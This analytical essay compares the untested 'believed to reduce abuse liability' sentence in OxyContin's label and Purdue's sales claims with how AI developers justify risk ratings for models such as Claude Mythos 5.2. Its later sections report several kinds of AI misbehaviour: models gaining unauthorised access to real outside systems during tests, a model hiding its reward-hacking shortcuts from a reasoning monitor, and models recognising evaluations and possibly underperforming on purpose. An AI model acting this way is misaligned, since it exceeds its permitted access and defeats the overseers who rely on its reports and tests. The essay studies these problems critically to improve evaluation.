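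Purdue maintains that FDA added the sentence. Its main evidence is the testimony of Robert Reder, the employee who discussed the label with the agency. He said that Purdue had not asked for the wording and that, as best he could recall, FDA had added it on its own initiative. He was not surprised and did not ask why. Purdue also says this matches the recollection of Curtis Wright, who supervised FDA's review and later worked for Purdue.

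In the deposition, the lawyer questioning Reder also referred to earlier wording that said "we have not done any studies" of the abuse liability of the controlled-release form. Reder did not dispute this description and defended the new wording as a more general statement based on the theory of slow absorption. If the lawyer described the earlier text correctly, the new wording replaced an accurate admission that the question was untested with a reassuring belief.

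Marketplace pointed out to Purdue that the sentence was missing from a December 1994 draft of the label but appeared in an August 1995 version. Between those dates, Purdue received market research from focus groups with 40 doctors. According to the research, "the biggest negative" of OxyContin was its abuse potential. Purdue denies that the focus groups influenced the label. The research gave the company a possible motive for adding the sentence, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

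Critics give a different account. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Where is the scrutiny over FDA's role in the overdose epidemic?*, the journalist Chris Mondics and Andrew Kolodny, who later petitioned for the retraction of Purdue's osteoarthritis article, wrote that Purdue had proposed the sentence. According to a 2006 Justice Department memo they cited, Wright invited Purdue officials to a hotel room to help draft FDA's response to the application. They also wrote that early drafts indicated OxyContin could be abused as easily as other prescription opioids. Kolodny has been an expert witness in the opioid litigation, and the article does not quote a document in which Purdue proposes the sentence.

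It remains unsettled whether Purdue or FDA wrote the sentence. Purdue's account rests on the memories of two men who worked for it, and the critics' account rests on a description of a memo. In both accounts, the sentence was written without a study of OxyContin's abuse liability. Either Purdue proposed the sentence and FDA accepted it without support in the application, or FDA added it and Purdue accepted a valuable claim that it knew it had never tested.

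Bavli (2023), in *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, argues that FDA made a preventable error whatever it believed, and that the sentence failed the agency's own requirement that labels give accurate information and avoid implied claims without evidence. FDA officials later called the original wording "unfortunate". The agency's belief was a reasonable hypothesis in 1995, given the experience with MS Contin and the research on other drugs. But FDA could have left it out of the label, or printed it beside a plain statement that nobody had tested it.

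### How the wording hid the missing study

The phrase "is believed" leaves out who believed it. According to Jenkins, the FDA did, but a doctor might have assumed that addiction researchers generally did. The phrase also makes the sentence almost impossible to refute, because it stays true as long as somebody believes the theory, however much people abuse the drug. Reder relied on this vagueness when he defended the sentence: "It's believed to. It doesn't say it definitely does."

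The words "a drug" cause a similar problem. The sentence makes a general point about drugs and mentions OxyContin only as an example of delayed absorption, but most readers would take it to mean that OxyContin itself had a lower abuse liability. The sentence also leaves out the size of the reduction and the point of comparison, which could be morphine, a crushed OxyContin tablet, or the same dose of immediate-release oxycodone.

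The sentence was a claim of reduced risk, and a reduced risk can still be high. Even a critic, Bavli, read more into it, summarising the label as stating that OxyContin had low misuse and addiction liability.

A testable claim would have described a result, for example that experienced opioid users liked 40 mg of OxyContin less than 40 mg of immediate-release oxycodone when they swallowed both whole, and that nobody had tested crushed tablets. Purdue could have attempted such a study before approval, since researchers had already used volunteers' ratings to compare slow- and fast-release alprazolam.

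The 2001 revision replaced the sentence with a boxed warning that OxyContin has "an abuse liability similar to morphine". The label kept a similar reassurance, that addiction in properly managed patients "has been reported to be rare", but this time the next sentence stated the limitation: "data are not available to establish the true incidence of addiction" in patients with chronic pain.

### One indication, two readings

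The sentence mattered more because the label allowed doctors to prescribe OxyContin to a wide range of patients. The 1995 indication covered "moderate to severe pain" for which an opioid was appropriate "for more than a few days". It did not limit the drug to pain from cancer or any other particular cause.

In 2001 FDA changed the indication to moderate to severe pain that required continuous, around-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time". The revised label also ruled out taking the drug only as needed. FDA believed the change narrowed the indication, and Jenkins said the new warnings were meant to make doctors less likely to prescribe OxyContin for milder pain.

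In a 2002 document quoted in Brillient's external review for FDA, Purdue described the change as expanding the indication and creating "enormous opportunities". Purdue reasoned that the new wording applied to "any patient" with persistent pain of the required severity. It expected that no other opioid seeking approval would get such a broad label again.

Both readings have some basis in the text. The new indication excluded patients who needed an opioid for only a week or two, or only now and then. But it still covered every cause of pain and set no maximum length of treatment, so a patient who would have arthritis for decades could qualify. Purdue could also present "an extended period of time" as approval for long-term use. As Brillient points out, the old indication hadn't limited the cause of pain either, so the expansion came mostly from how Purdue planned to use the wording. FDA could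 have reduced the ambiguity by naming patients who should not receive the drug for long periods.

### Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

AI developers also publish short risk statements that depend partly on theory. A current example is about Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, but without some of its biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations must apply for access.

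Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk as "low", meaning it sees a low chance that the model will cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. But he describes Anthropic's decisions about risk categories as "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but he disputes one about automating AI research.

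The system card for Mythos 5.2 presents its alignment risk assessment as an update to earlier work. The fuller argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which focuses on the earlier Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it covers events up to July 15. The "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 therefore relies partly on an argument Anthropic made about other models.

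One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim.

One supporting argument is that Anthropic tested the models' alignment and concluded that such misalignment was unlikely. For Mythos 5.2, the company added new tests, including an automated audit of behaviour and checks of whether the model would break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. These tests are direct evidence about the released model, and Purdue had no such evidence for its claim about abuse.

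The other supporting arguments depend more on reasoning. Anthropic argues from its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, and from the way it trained the models in question. In each case, it must infer that what it observed applies to the new model. The argument from earlier models resembles FDA's reliance on MS Contin, since both treat a predecessor's good record as evidence about its successor.

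Anthropic describes two of the four conclusions as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely", yet the overall claim is "very unlikely". That can be sound if the arguments are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, four independent arguments would cut the odds to one eighty-first of their starting value. But if two of them would look the same whether or not a model was hiding its aims, only the other two would count, and the odds would fall to one ninth. A reviewer needs to know how far the arguments share the same weakness before accepting "very unlikely".

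Anthropic also relies on judgement when it claims to have considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and when it settles on the word "low". Testing can inform both decisions, but no test can show that a list of dangers is complete. Several other claims concern mitigations, such as monitoring the models' activity inside the company. Anthropic reports testing some of this monitoring, but it must still partly infer whether the monitoring would stop a rare catastrophe.

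Anthropic includes important caveats with this argument. It warns that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it thinks. Their abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as they grow, and some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. OxyContin's first label had no comparable caveats beside its sentence on abuse.

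Outside evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked parts of this work for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's report, so they could examine the company's reasoning but not the test records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

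METR (2026) separately examined whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. Its summary stated its belief more clearly than the OxyContin label did, because readers can see who holds the belief and judge the evidence for it. METR used the words "We believe" when it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and said this belief rested mainly on one programming task and on information from Anthropic.

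### How the rating changed in 2026

The same word can hide a change in the assessment. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In September, it raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.2 is still rated "low", but someone who reads only that the risk "remains low" would not learn that Anthropic had rated it "very low" in June.

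*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on four occasions during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant records, which Anthropic found while preparing material for METR, and it then discovered the fourth case. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

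Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the incidents and changing its rating. The revision shows that evidence can count against Anthropic's claim, whereas nobody could refute the sentence in the OxyContin label by observing abuse. Reviewers should ask for the reason for each rating change, because "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse and Anthropic's summary once used the wrong one.

### When a mechanism is good evidence

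A mechanism that predicts an effect is often enough to justify a precaution before anyone has measured the effect. FDA did not need a dangerous trial on volunteers to warn against injecting crushed OxyContin, because the amount of oxycodone in the tablet was reason enough. Reassurance needs stronger evidence, because people who believe it may take more risk.

Reasoning from a mechanism is also legitimate when a direct test is impossible. Anthropic cannot observe a model in every situation it will encounter, and it cannot safely let a model attempt a catastrophe as a test. It has to infer how the model is likely to behave in untested situations from its training and its behavior elsewhere. The inference is useful if Anthropic explains the conditions it depends on and what evidence would change its conclusion.

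A mechanism is much weaker evidence when a practical test is available and nobody has run it. Purdue could have compared whole OxyContin tablets with immediate-release oxycodone and studied the effects of crushing the OxyContin tablets in the laboratory. The company's own extraction study shows that such laboratory work was practical.

A predecessor's record is also limited evidence about a new product. Purdue could not tell from how people had used MS Contin, one slow-release opioid, what they would do with a different one that it promoted heavily to family doctors for pain outside cancer. Similarly, Anthropic's experience with earlier models is most informative when the new model closely resembles them. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up in ability, and Anthropic warns that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale, so the earlier record should count for less.

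A reviewer could ask Anthropic how it would rate Mythos 5.2 without the argument from earlier models. If the tests of Mythos 5.2 and the evidence on its mitigations still supported "low", the earlier record would be useful additional evidence. If they did not, the rating would depend on Mythos 5.2 resembling the earlier models, which the company has good reason to doubt.

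## What short and narrow trials could not show

The sentence on abuse liability in OxyContin's label was not based on any clinical study. The claim that the drug relieved pain had been tested clinically, but a trial that lasts for weeks can't show what happens to people who take a drug for years. The original label set no limit on the length of treatment, as Purdue Pharma (2019) noted when it disputed a *60 Minutes* report. The label advised doctors treating long-term pain to reassess the need for opioids periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months. A patient first reassessed at six months would have taken OxyContin for about thirteen times as long as the volunteers in the only trial that critics regard as adequate.

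### One adequate trial or six

Kolodny (2020), in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*, argues that FDA approved OxyContin based on one adequate and well-controlled study, a two-week trial in people with osteoarthritis, rather than the usual two. Purdue counts 24 studies with more than 700 patients: six well-controlled clinical studies, four other clinical studies, and 14 pharmacokinetic studies, which track how much of a drug is in the blood over time. Kolodny has testified for states and counties suing opioid manufacturers, and Purdue was a defendant, so both had an interest in how the studies were counted.

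Part of the disagreement may come from trials that had no placebo group. Purdue's studies compared OxyContin with immediate-release oxycodone and found the two about equal. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, explain why such a result is hard to interpret on its own. Pain often improves on placebo, and few painkillers beat placebo in every trial, so two drugs can come out equal because both worked or because neither did. The objection is weaker when the older drug is well established, as oxycodone was, but reviewers still have reason to count such studies separately.

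The number of trials matters less than either side suggests. Six two-week trials would give firmer evidence than one about the first two weeks, but no evidence about the second year. Purdue's longer osteoarthritis study could not provide that evidence either, because most of its patients had left before 12 months.

### What manufacturers measured in 48 applications

Short trials were normal for opioids. Heyward and colleagues' *Key Evidence Supporting Prescription Opioids* (2020) examined 48 applications for opioid painkillers that the FDA approved between 1997 and 2018. Of the 39 for chronic pain, only 21 had at least one pivotal trial, the kind a manufacturer relies on to show that a drug works. The 28 pivotal trials for these products had a median length of 12 weeks and a median of 299 patients. None ran longer than 12 weeks, according to Medical Xpress' *Over 2 decades, the FDA consistently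 approved new opioids based on studies* (2020). For acute pain, such as pain after surgery, the median trial lasted one day.

Many applications had no pivotal trial partly because they covered new versions of old drugs. Only one of the 48 was for a new active ingredient, and a manufacturer can often rely on what FDA already knows about an earlier product. That reliance is not reassuring here, because Heyward and colleagues found similar gaps in the original applications they could obtain.

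There was even less evidence on safety. Of the 39 applications for chronic pain, 15 assessed tolerance, the need for more of the drug to get the same relief. Eight systematically assessed diversion, meaning patients giving or selling their tablets to others, and seven systematically measured non-medical use. Only 13% reported overdose symptoms, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Was FDA Lax in Approving Opioids Too Easily?*. Doctors in the other trials may still have recorded an overdose or a case of misuse as an individual side effect, but nobody can calculate a rate from such records without a systematic search.

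The FDA approved 16 of these opioids between 2012 and 2018, when the scale of the overdose crisis was well known. Peter Lurie, a coauthor of the study and former FDA official, told MDedge in *'Overwhelming evidence' FDA's opioid approval process is shoddy* that the agency has the authority to demand more rigorous trials. He thinks it hesitates because it tries to treat manufacturers equally, and stricter demands would require a new applicant to do more than its competitors had done. Another coauthor was a consultant to plaintiffs suing opioid manufacturers. HCPLive reported that the team recommended pivotal trials of at least 24 weeks, which is double the usual maximum but still only a small part of treatment for a disease such as arthritis.

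Trials also enrolled a narrow range of people. One tested ALO-02, an extended-release oxycodone product, in people with chronic back pain but excluded anyone with documented drug or alcohol abuse in the previous two years, according to *Patient-reported health-related quality of life, work productivity, and activity impairment during treatment*. Excluding them was ethically justified because an opioid could seriously harm them, but it also meant that the trial could not estimate the risk of addiction in the people most likely to become addicted.

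Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug to patients it isn't meant for. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* covered 153,385 episodes of treatment with opioids labelled only for people whose bodies are already used to opioids. More than half of the patients had no sign of such tolerance in their insurance claims or health records. These records may have missed some earlier prescriptions, but the proportion is too large for a manufacturer to assume that patients in ordinary practice will resemble those in its trials.

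### How an enriched trial selects its patients

Seventeen of the 21 chronic-pain products with a pivotal trial (81%) won approval based on trials designed to exclude patients who could not tolerate the drug, had early side effects or felt little immediate benefit. The most common such design in chronic pain is the enriched enrollment randomized withdrawal trial, or enriched trial. All participants first take the drug for several weeks, knowing what it is. Investigators then keep only the patients who tolerate it and whose pain has fallen enough, for example by 30%. They randomise these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, without telling them which.

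Suppose 1,000 people with back pain start a drug. After six weeks, 400 have dropped out because they felt sick or got no relief. Investigators randomly assign 300 of the remaining 600 to stay on the drug and 300 to switch to placebo. Twelve weeks later, 180 people on the drug (60%) and 120 on placebo (40%) still have relief. The manufacturer can accurately report an advantage of 20 percentage points, or say that patients on the drug were 50% more likely to keep their relief.

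A doctor with a new patient needs to know the benefit among everyone who started the drug, because nobody can tell beforehand whether that patient will be among the 600. If all 600 had stayed on the drug, about 360 would have kept their relief, compared with 240 if all had switched to placebo. The difference is 120 people, or 12 for every 100 who started. This assumes that the 400 who dropped out gained nothing lasting from the drug.

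Even a benefit for 12 of every 100 starters may be an overestimate. Patients who switch to placebo after six weeks on an opioid may go through withdrawal, which can make pain worse. That extra pain would make the drug look more effective than it is. If withdrawal accounted for half of the 20-point gap, the benefit would fall to 6 for every 100 starters. The published result would be 60% against 40% whether or not withdrawal contributed to the gap.

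Kolodny adds that withdrawal can reveal to patients that they are on placebo. Patients who have felt the drug's effects for six weeks may also notice when those effects stop. Once they know, their expectations can influence how they rate their pain. The design also hides side effects, because the people who had the worst ones have left before the comparison begins. In the invented trial, a table of side effects from the randomised phase would describe 600 people who had already tolerated the drug.

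### The defence of enriched trials

Supporters reply that enriched trials resemble good medical practice. A doctor normally stops prescribing a painkiller if it doesn't help, so the patients who continue are much like the 600. Dworkin and colleagues mention this argument alongside the design's limits. An enriched trial can show whether someone who is doing well on a drug should stay on it.

Nadeau, Wu and Lawhern (2021), in *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, argue that ordinary trials may be biased against opioids. The dose that works varies about thirteenfold between patients, and it can take months to find a suitable drug and raise the dose gradually. Many ordinary trials last a month or less and raise the dose too fast, which makes side effects worse. Patients in severe pain also tend to drop out if they are given a placebo, so investigators often enrol people with milder pain, who have less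 to gain from an opioid.

Their main example is a trial of extended-release oxymorphone for back pain. It began with 250 patients, and investigators randomised the 143 who reached a stable dose. Within three months, 53% of the placebo group had dropped out because of inadequate relief, compared with 11% of those kept on the drug. That 42-point gap is equivalent to about 24 people for every 100 who started the trial, twice the figure in the invented example. The investigators also gave the placebo group some oxycodone to ease withdrawal. This partly answers Kolodny's objection, but it doesn't show how much withdrawal remained or how many patients guessed that they had lost the drug.

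Nadeau and colleagues write that enriched trials "suggest the possibilities rather than proving the case", and they propose a better version. Investigators would secretly lower the dose by, say, 10% a month instead of switching patients to placebo. Patients would be less likely to have withdrawal symptoms or notice the change, and the trial could run for much longer.

A statistical paper from September offers the design some support. Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, analysed 36 enriched trials, 22 of them in pain. Neither how much patients had improved in the open phase nor how strictly investigators had then selected them had a statistically significant effect on the difference between drug and placebo. Both made patients' results more variable, and Lehert recommends adjusting for them. In his calculations, a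 trial with a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect would then need 34 patients per group instead of 66.

Lehert's result is limited evidence against bias, because with only 36 trials a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. He also compared enriched trials with one another, so his method could miss a bias that inflated all of them by a similar amount. Opioid withdrawal could cause such a bias, and he notes that it can make an ineffective drug look better than placebo. His paper helps researchers analyse an enriched trial more precisely, but the trial's result still doesn't estimate the drug's effect in new patients.

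### Pain relief in longer trials

A review published in July, *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia* (Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues, 2026), compared the two designs. It combined trials of opioids for osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain. It included 27 ordinary trials, most with a placebo group, and analysed enriched trials separately. The main outcome was the share of patients who had meaningful relief, usually a fall in pain of at least 30%. A ratio above 1 means relief was more common on opioids, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

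| Type and length of trial | Trials with this outcome | Ratio of patients with relief, opioid to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 4 weeks | 8 | 1.42 | 1.08 to 1.89 |
| Ordinary, 4 to 12 weeks | 3 | 1.04 | 0.84 to 1.30 |
| Ordinary, 12 weeks or more | 9 | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| Enriched, 12 weeks or more | 9 | 1.29 | 1.22 to 1.37 |

In the short trials, about one extra patient in seven got meaningful relief from an opioid. The longer ordinary trials showed no clear benefit, and their result slightly favoured the control group. Enriched trials of the same length showed a 29% advantage for opioids. A reviewer who saw only the enriched trials would conclude that opioids still worked well after three months, which the ordinary trials give reason to doubt.

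In the review, the average advantage of opioids on a 100-point pain scale shrank from 6 points in short trials to 3 in long ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. Even the short-term advantage was below the 10 points the researchers considered meaningful. The shrinking advantage doesn't prove that opioids stop working, because the review compared separate trials of different lengths and did not follow the same patients over time. The results of the long trials also varied considerably. Froentjes and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as having no relief, which lowers an opioid's score when patients leave because of side effects. That is reasonable for judging whether starting an opioid helps, but less so for judging only whether the drug dulls pain.

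Two other findings make the result harder to dismiss. Small trials unfavourable to opioids seemed to be missing from the literature, so the published record probably makes the drugs look better than they are. Also, 10 of 37 otherwise eligible opioid trials used the enriched design, compared with none of 49 trials of paracetamol or anti-inflammatory gels and creams. This design is poorly suited to opioids because stopping them can itself cause pain.

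### What zero harmful events can rule out

Trials that are long enough can still be too small to detect rare harm. If a harmful event did not happen in any of *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one case passes without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. With 299 patients, the median for the chronic-pain trials, the upper limit is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a trial of that size would have about a 5% chance of recording no events.

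At a limit of 1%, up to 10,000 of every million people who took the drug could have an overdose, even though the trial had seen none. Combining the more than 700 patients in Purdue's studies would lower the limit to about 0.4%, or 4,000 people in a million. But this lower limit would hold only if investigators in every study had looked properly for overdoses, and most opioid applications did not show a systematic search for overdose or misuse.

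The rule applies only to cases like those tested. A clean 12-week trial of patients with no history of addiction doesn't show how high the rate could be in the second year, or among people with such a history. Adding more patients of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to other patients.

The same calculation works for an AI model. If a developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, it could still answer up to about 3 in 1,000 similar requests. If users sent a million such requests a month, that could mean up to about 3,000 dangerous answers. The real limit could be higher, because test prompts are often variations on a few ideas, and 1,000 rewordings of 20 questions contain much less information than 1,000 independent questions. People trying to misuse a model also keep trying new requests until one works, then share it, rather than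 choosing requests at random.

The rule shows that testing alone can't be enough for very rare catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a yearly limit of one in ten million. To support that limit by observation alone, a developer would need the equivalent of 30 million years without a disaster.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Many AI safety tests are short as well. A tester sends a model one or a few requests and grades the answers. Users may talk to a chatbot for hours and return to the same conversation for weeks.

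In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. In OpenAI's example, the model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The model would still pass a test that ended after its first response.

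OpenAI has since tested longer conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, reported that the company's latest model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This was a better test because it covered long conversations, where OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak. The model could still have failed in up to 5% of them, and because OpenAI picked difficult cases, that figure can't be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use.

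OpenAI also relies on layers of protection beyond the model's training, including blocking safeguards and monitoring after release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A separate filter might be less affected by conversation length than the model is. But if it read only the latest few messages, it could miss a request that a user had spread over a hundred.

Outsiders were still finding problems in October 2026, when the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026). An overall rating can't show whether safeguards still weaken as conversations get longer. To find that out, a tester would have to make the same request at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 500, and compare the failure rates.

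### Measuring a substitute for the real outcome

A surrogate endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one that matters, usually because it is quicker or easier. Dworkin and colleagues explain that in medicine this means any measure that does not directly capture how patients feel, function or survive. The 14 pharmacokinetic studies in Purdue's count used a surrogate, the amount of oxycodone in the blood. Those measurements helped the company work out how often patients should take a tablet, but they could not show whether patients would still have relief, or be addicted, a year later.

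AI developers often use a model's written reasoning as a surrogate for its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for misbehaviour. For example, a model may write that it will take a shortcut, such as producing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Counting these statements is easier than inspecting all the code, and the count is useful as long as the model usually writes down the shortcuts it takes.

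*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have reported a large improvement, even though much of the change was in what the model disclosed.

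This was an accident in one training run, so it can't show how large the effect would be in other models. The explanation is still plausible, because the penalty let the model score better by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google could see the problem only because it could detect shortcuts without relying on the model to admit them. A reviewer who sees a fall in reported misbehaviour should ask the developer for the same kind of check.

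Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were more cautious with a similar measurement. They used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models in tests, and compared its results with examples that people had found by hand. Because the monitor could still miss cases, AISI told readers to treat its results as a lower bound on attempted cheating. The monitor had the usual limits of a surrogate, but readers knew that any error was likely to be an undercount.

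### Models that suspect a test

A drug acts on the body in the same way inside and outside a trial, although patients may behave differently. An AI model, however, can recognise that it may be under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might then appear harmless in the test and behave differently in use. Enriched trials have a similar problem, because patients who work out that they are on placebo may report their pain differently.

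Researchers can sometimes detect this recognition inside a model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They found that probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model.

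More recent models often notice tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A misaligned model would have the most reason to hide its aims in this kind of test.

How often a model mentions that it suspects a test is a poor measure of how often it can recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and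 colleagues, 2026) examined whether models raised the possibility of a test unprompted, which is a separate question from whether they can identify one when asked.

The problem extends beyond alignment tests. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If a model did worse on purpose in a test for these risks, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

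The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model may suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. It may also be suspicious in ordinary use, in which case its test behaviour could be fairly typical. To find out, testers would need to know how often the model suspects a test when working for real users, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects one.

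The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much evidence could be lost when a model suspects a test. Suppose testers ran 1,000 cases and saw no misbehaviour, but the model suspected a test in 960 of them. The true rate of misbehaviour could be up to about 0.3% if all 1,000 cases counted, but up to about 7.5% if only the other 40 did. The higher figure still assumes that those 40 cases were typical of real use, and they may have been the ones that gave the model the fewest clues.

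## How sales messages went beyond the approved text

Many doctors learned about OxyContin partly from Purdue's sales representatives. By 2000, the representatives had between 70,500 and 94,000 doctors on their call lists, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. They typically visited each doctor every three or four weeks. Some of what they told doctors went far beyond the label FDA had approved.

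### From the label to the doctor's office

In 1995, Purdue held focus groups with primary care doctors, rheumatologists and surgeons to find out whether they would use OxyContin for pain outside cancer. The groups identified abuse as the drug's biggest drawback. In *Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee* (2007), the federal prosecutor in the later criminal case argued that Purdue also learned that doctors wanted a less addictive long-lasting painkiller, and understood that whoever sold one would dominate the market.

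OxyContin's label contained one sentence useful to the sales force, the untested statement that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". According to GAO, the label also described OxyContin's abuse liability as similar to morphine's. Supervisors told representatives to promote the drug with the sentence about delayed absorption.

Purdue admitted in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia that supervisors told sales representatives they could say OxyContin "potentially creates less chance for addiction than immediate-release opioids". It also admitted that some representatives went further, telling doctors that the drug had less addiction potential, caused no "buzz" and could help them "weed out" addicts and drug seekers.

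The supervisors' version replaced "abuse liability" with "addiction" and named the drugs that OxyContin supposedly improved on. The representatives then dropped "potentially". The "weed out" claim was especially dangerous because it implied that people seeking a high would not want OxyContin. A doctor who believed it might have been less suspicious of a patient who asked for the drug.

Representatives also told some doctors, as they had been trained to, that the oxycodone was harder to extract for injection. In its own test, Purdue had recovered 68% of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet. That is 6.8 mg, more than a 5 mg dose of immediate-release oxycodone. If the same method worked equally well on an 80 mg tablet, it would yield about 54 mg. Even if extraction took more effort than with an older product, a doctor could not have learned from the word "harder" how much drug a person could get.

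Purdue also benefited from many doctors' mistaken belief that morphine was stronger than oxycodone. In May 1997, staff acknowledged this belief but did not want to correct it through promotional material, publications or the sales force. According to recent studies cited by GAO, oxycodone is twice as potent as morphine. A reviewer checking Purdue's brochures for false sentences would not have found this problem.

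Representatives had a strong financial reason to sell. In 2001, their average salary was $55,000 and their average bonus was $71,500. Purdue estimated that bonuses tied to OxyContin rose from about $1 million in 1996 to about $40 million in 2001. The bonus formula raised sales quotas as sales grew, so a representative had to sell more each year to earn the same base bonus.

The admitted facts concern "certain" representatives and "some" health care providers, so they don't establish how many doctors heard the false claims. But the training of sales managers and the instructions from supervisors rule out that a few representatives simply invented the claims.

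### How the blood-level graph changed

In October 1995, two months before approval, Purdue asked FDA's advertising office to comment on its launch materials. The materials included a graph, drawn on a logarithmic scale, of blood oxycodone levels after taking OxyContin. In the accompanying text, Purdue promised "fewer 'peaks and valleys' than with immediate-release oxycodone".

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, as they would on an ordinary scale, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 10 to 20. Suppose the level of a drug in a patient's blood swings between 10 and 20 units. On an ordinary axis running from 0 to 20, the swing takes up half the height of the graph. On a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 20, it takes up log 2 ÷ log 20, or about 23%, so the same blood levels produce a much flatter curve.

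Pharmacologists have good reasons to use logarithmic scales. For example, if the body clears a constant share of a drug each hour, the decline appears on them as a straight line. The scale would also have flattened the curve for immediate-release oxycodone, so a graph with both curves would have allowed a fair comparison. On December 20, FDA's advertising office suggested that if Purdue wanted to compare blood levels in the text, it should show both products in the graphic "so that the reader can accurately interpret this claim". In January 1996 Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim.

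Purdue used the comparison again in December 1998, at a training for all its district sales managers. A pharmacist hired by the company showed them a different graph instead of the one based on clinical data. He falsely told them that OxyContin had significantly fewer peaks and troughs than short-acting opioids, and therefore caused less euphoria and had less potential for abuse. From about 1999, some new representatives drew their own versions during training at headquarters. These showed patients swinging between euphoria and pain on short-acting opioids but not on OxyContin. Some representatives then used similar graphs with doctors until mid-2001.

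*The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007) describes these graphs as exaggerating the differences in blood levels. Blood levels do rise and fall more often with immediate-release oxycodone, because patients take it four times a day instead of twice. But the average peak levels in the revised label were almost identical. An accurate graph would have given sales representatives little support for claiming that OxyContin avoided euphoric highs.

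FDA's advertising office had therefore spotted the weakness in the claim before the drug went on sale. Its advice led to changes in the launch materials, but the same claim still reached doctors through training and sales visits.

### Scientific papers as sales aids

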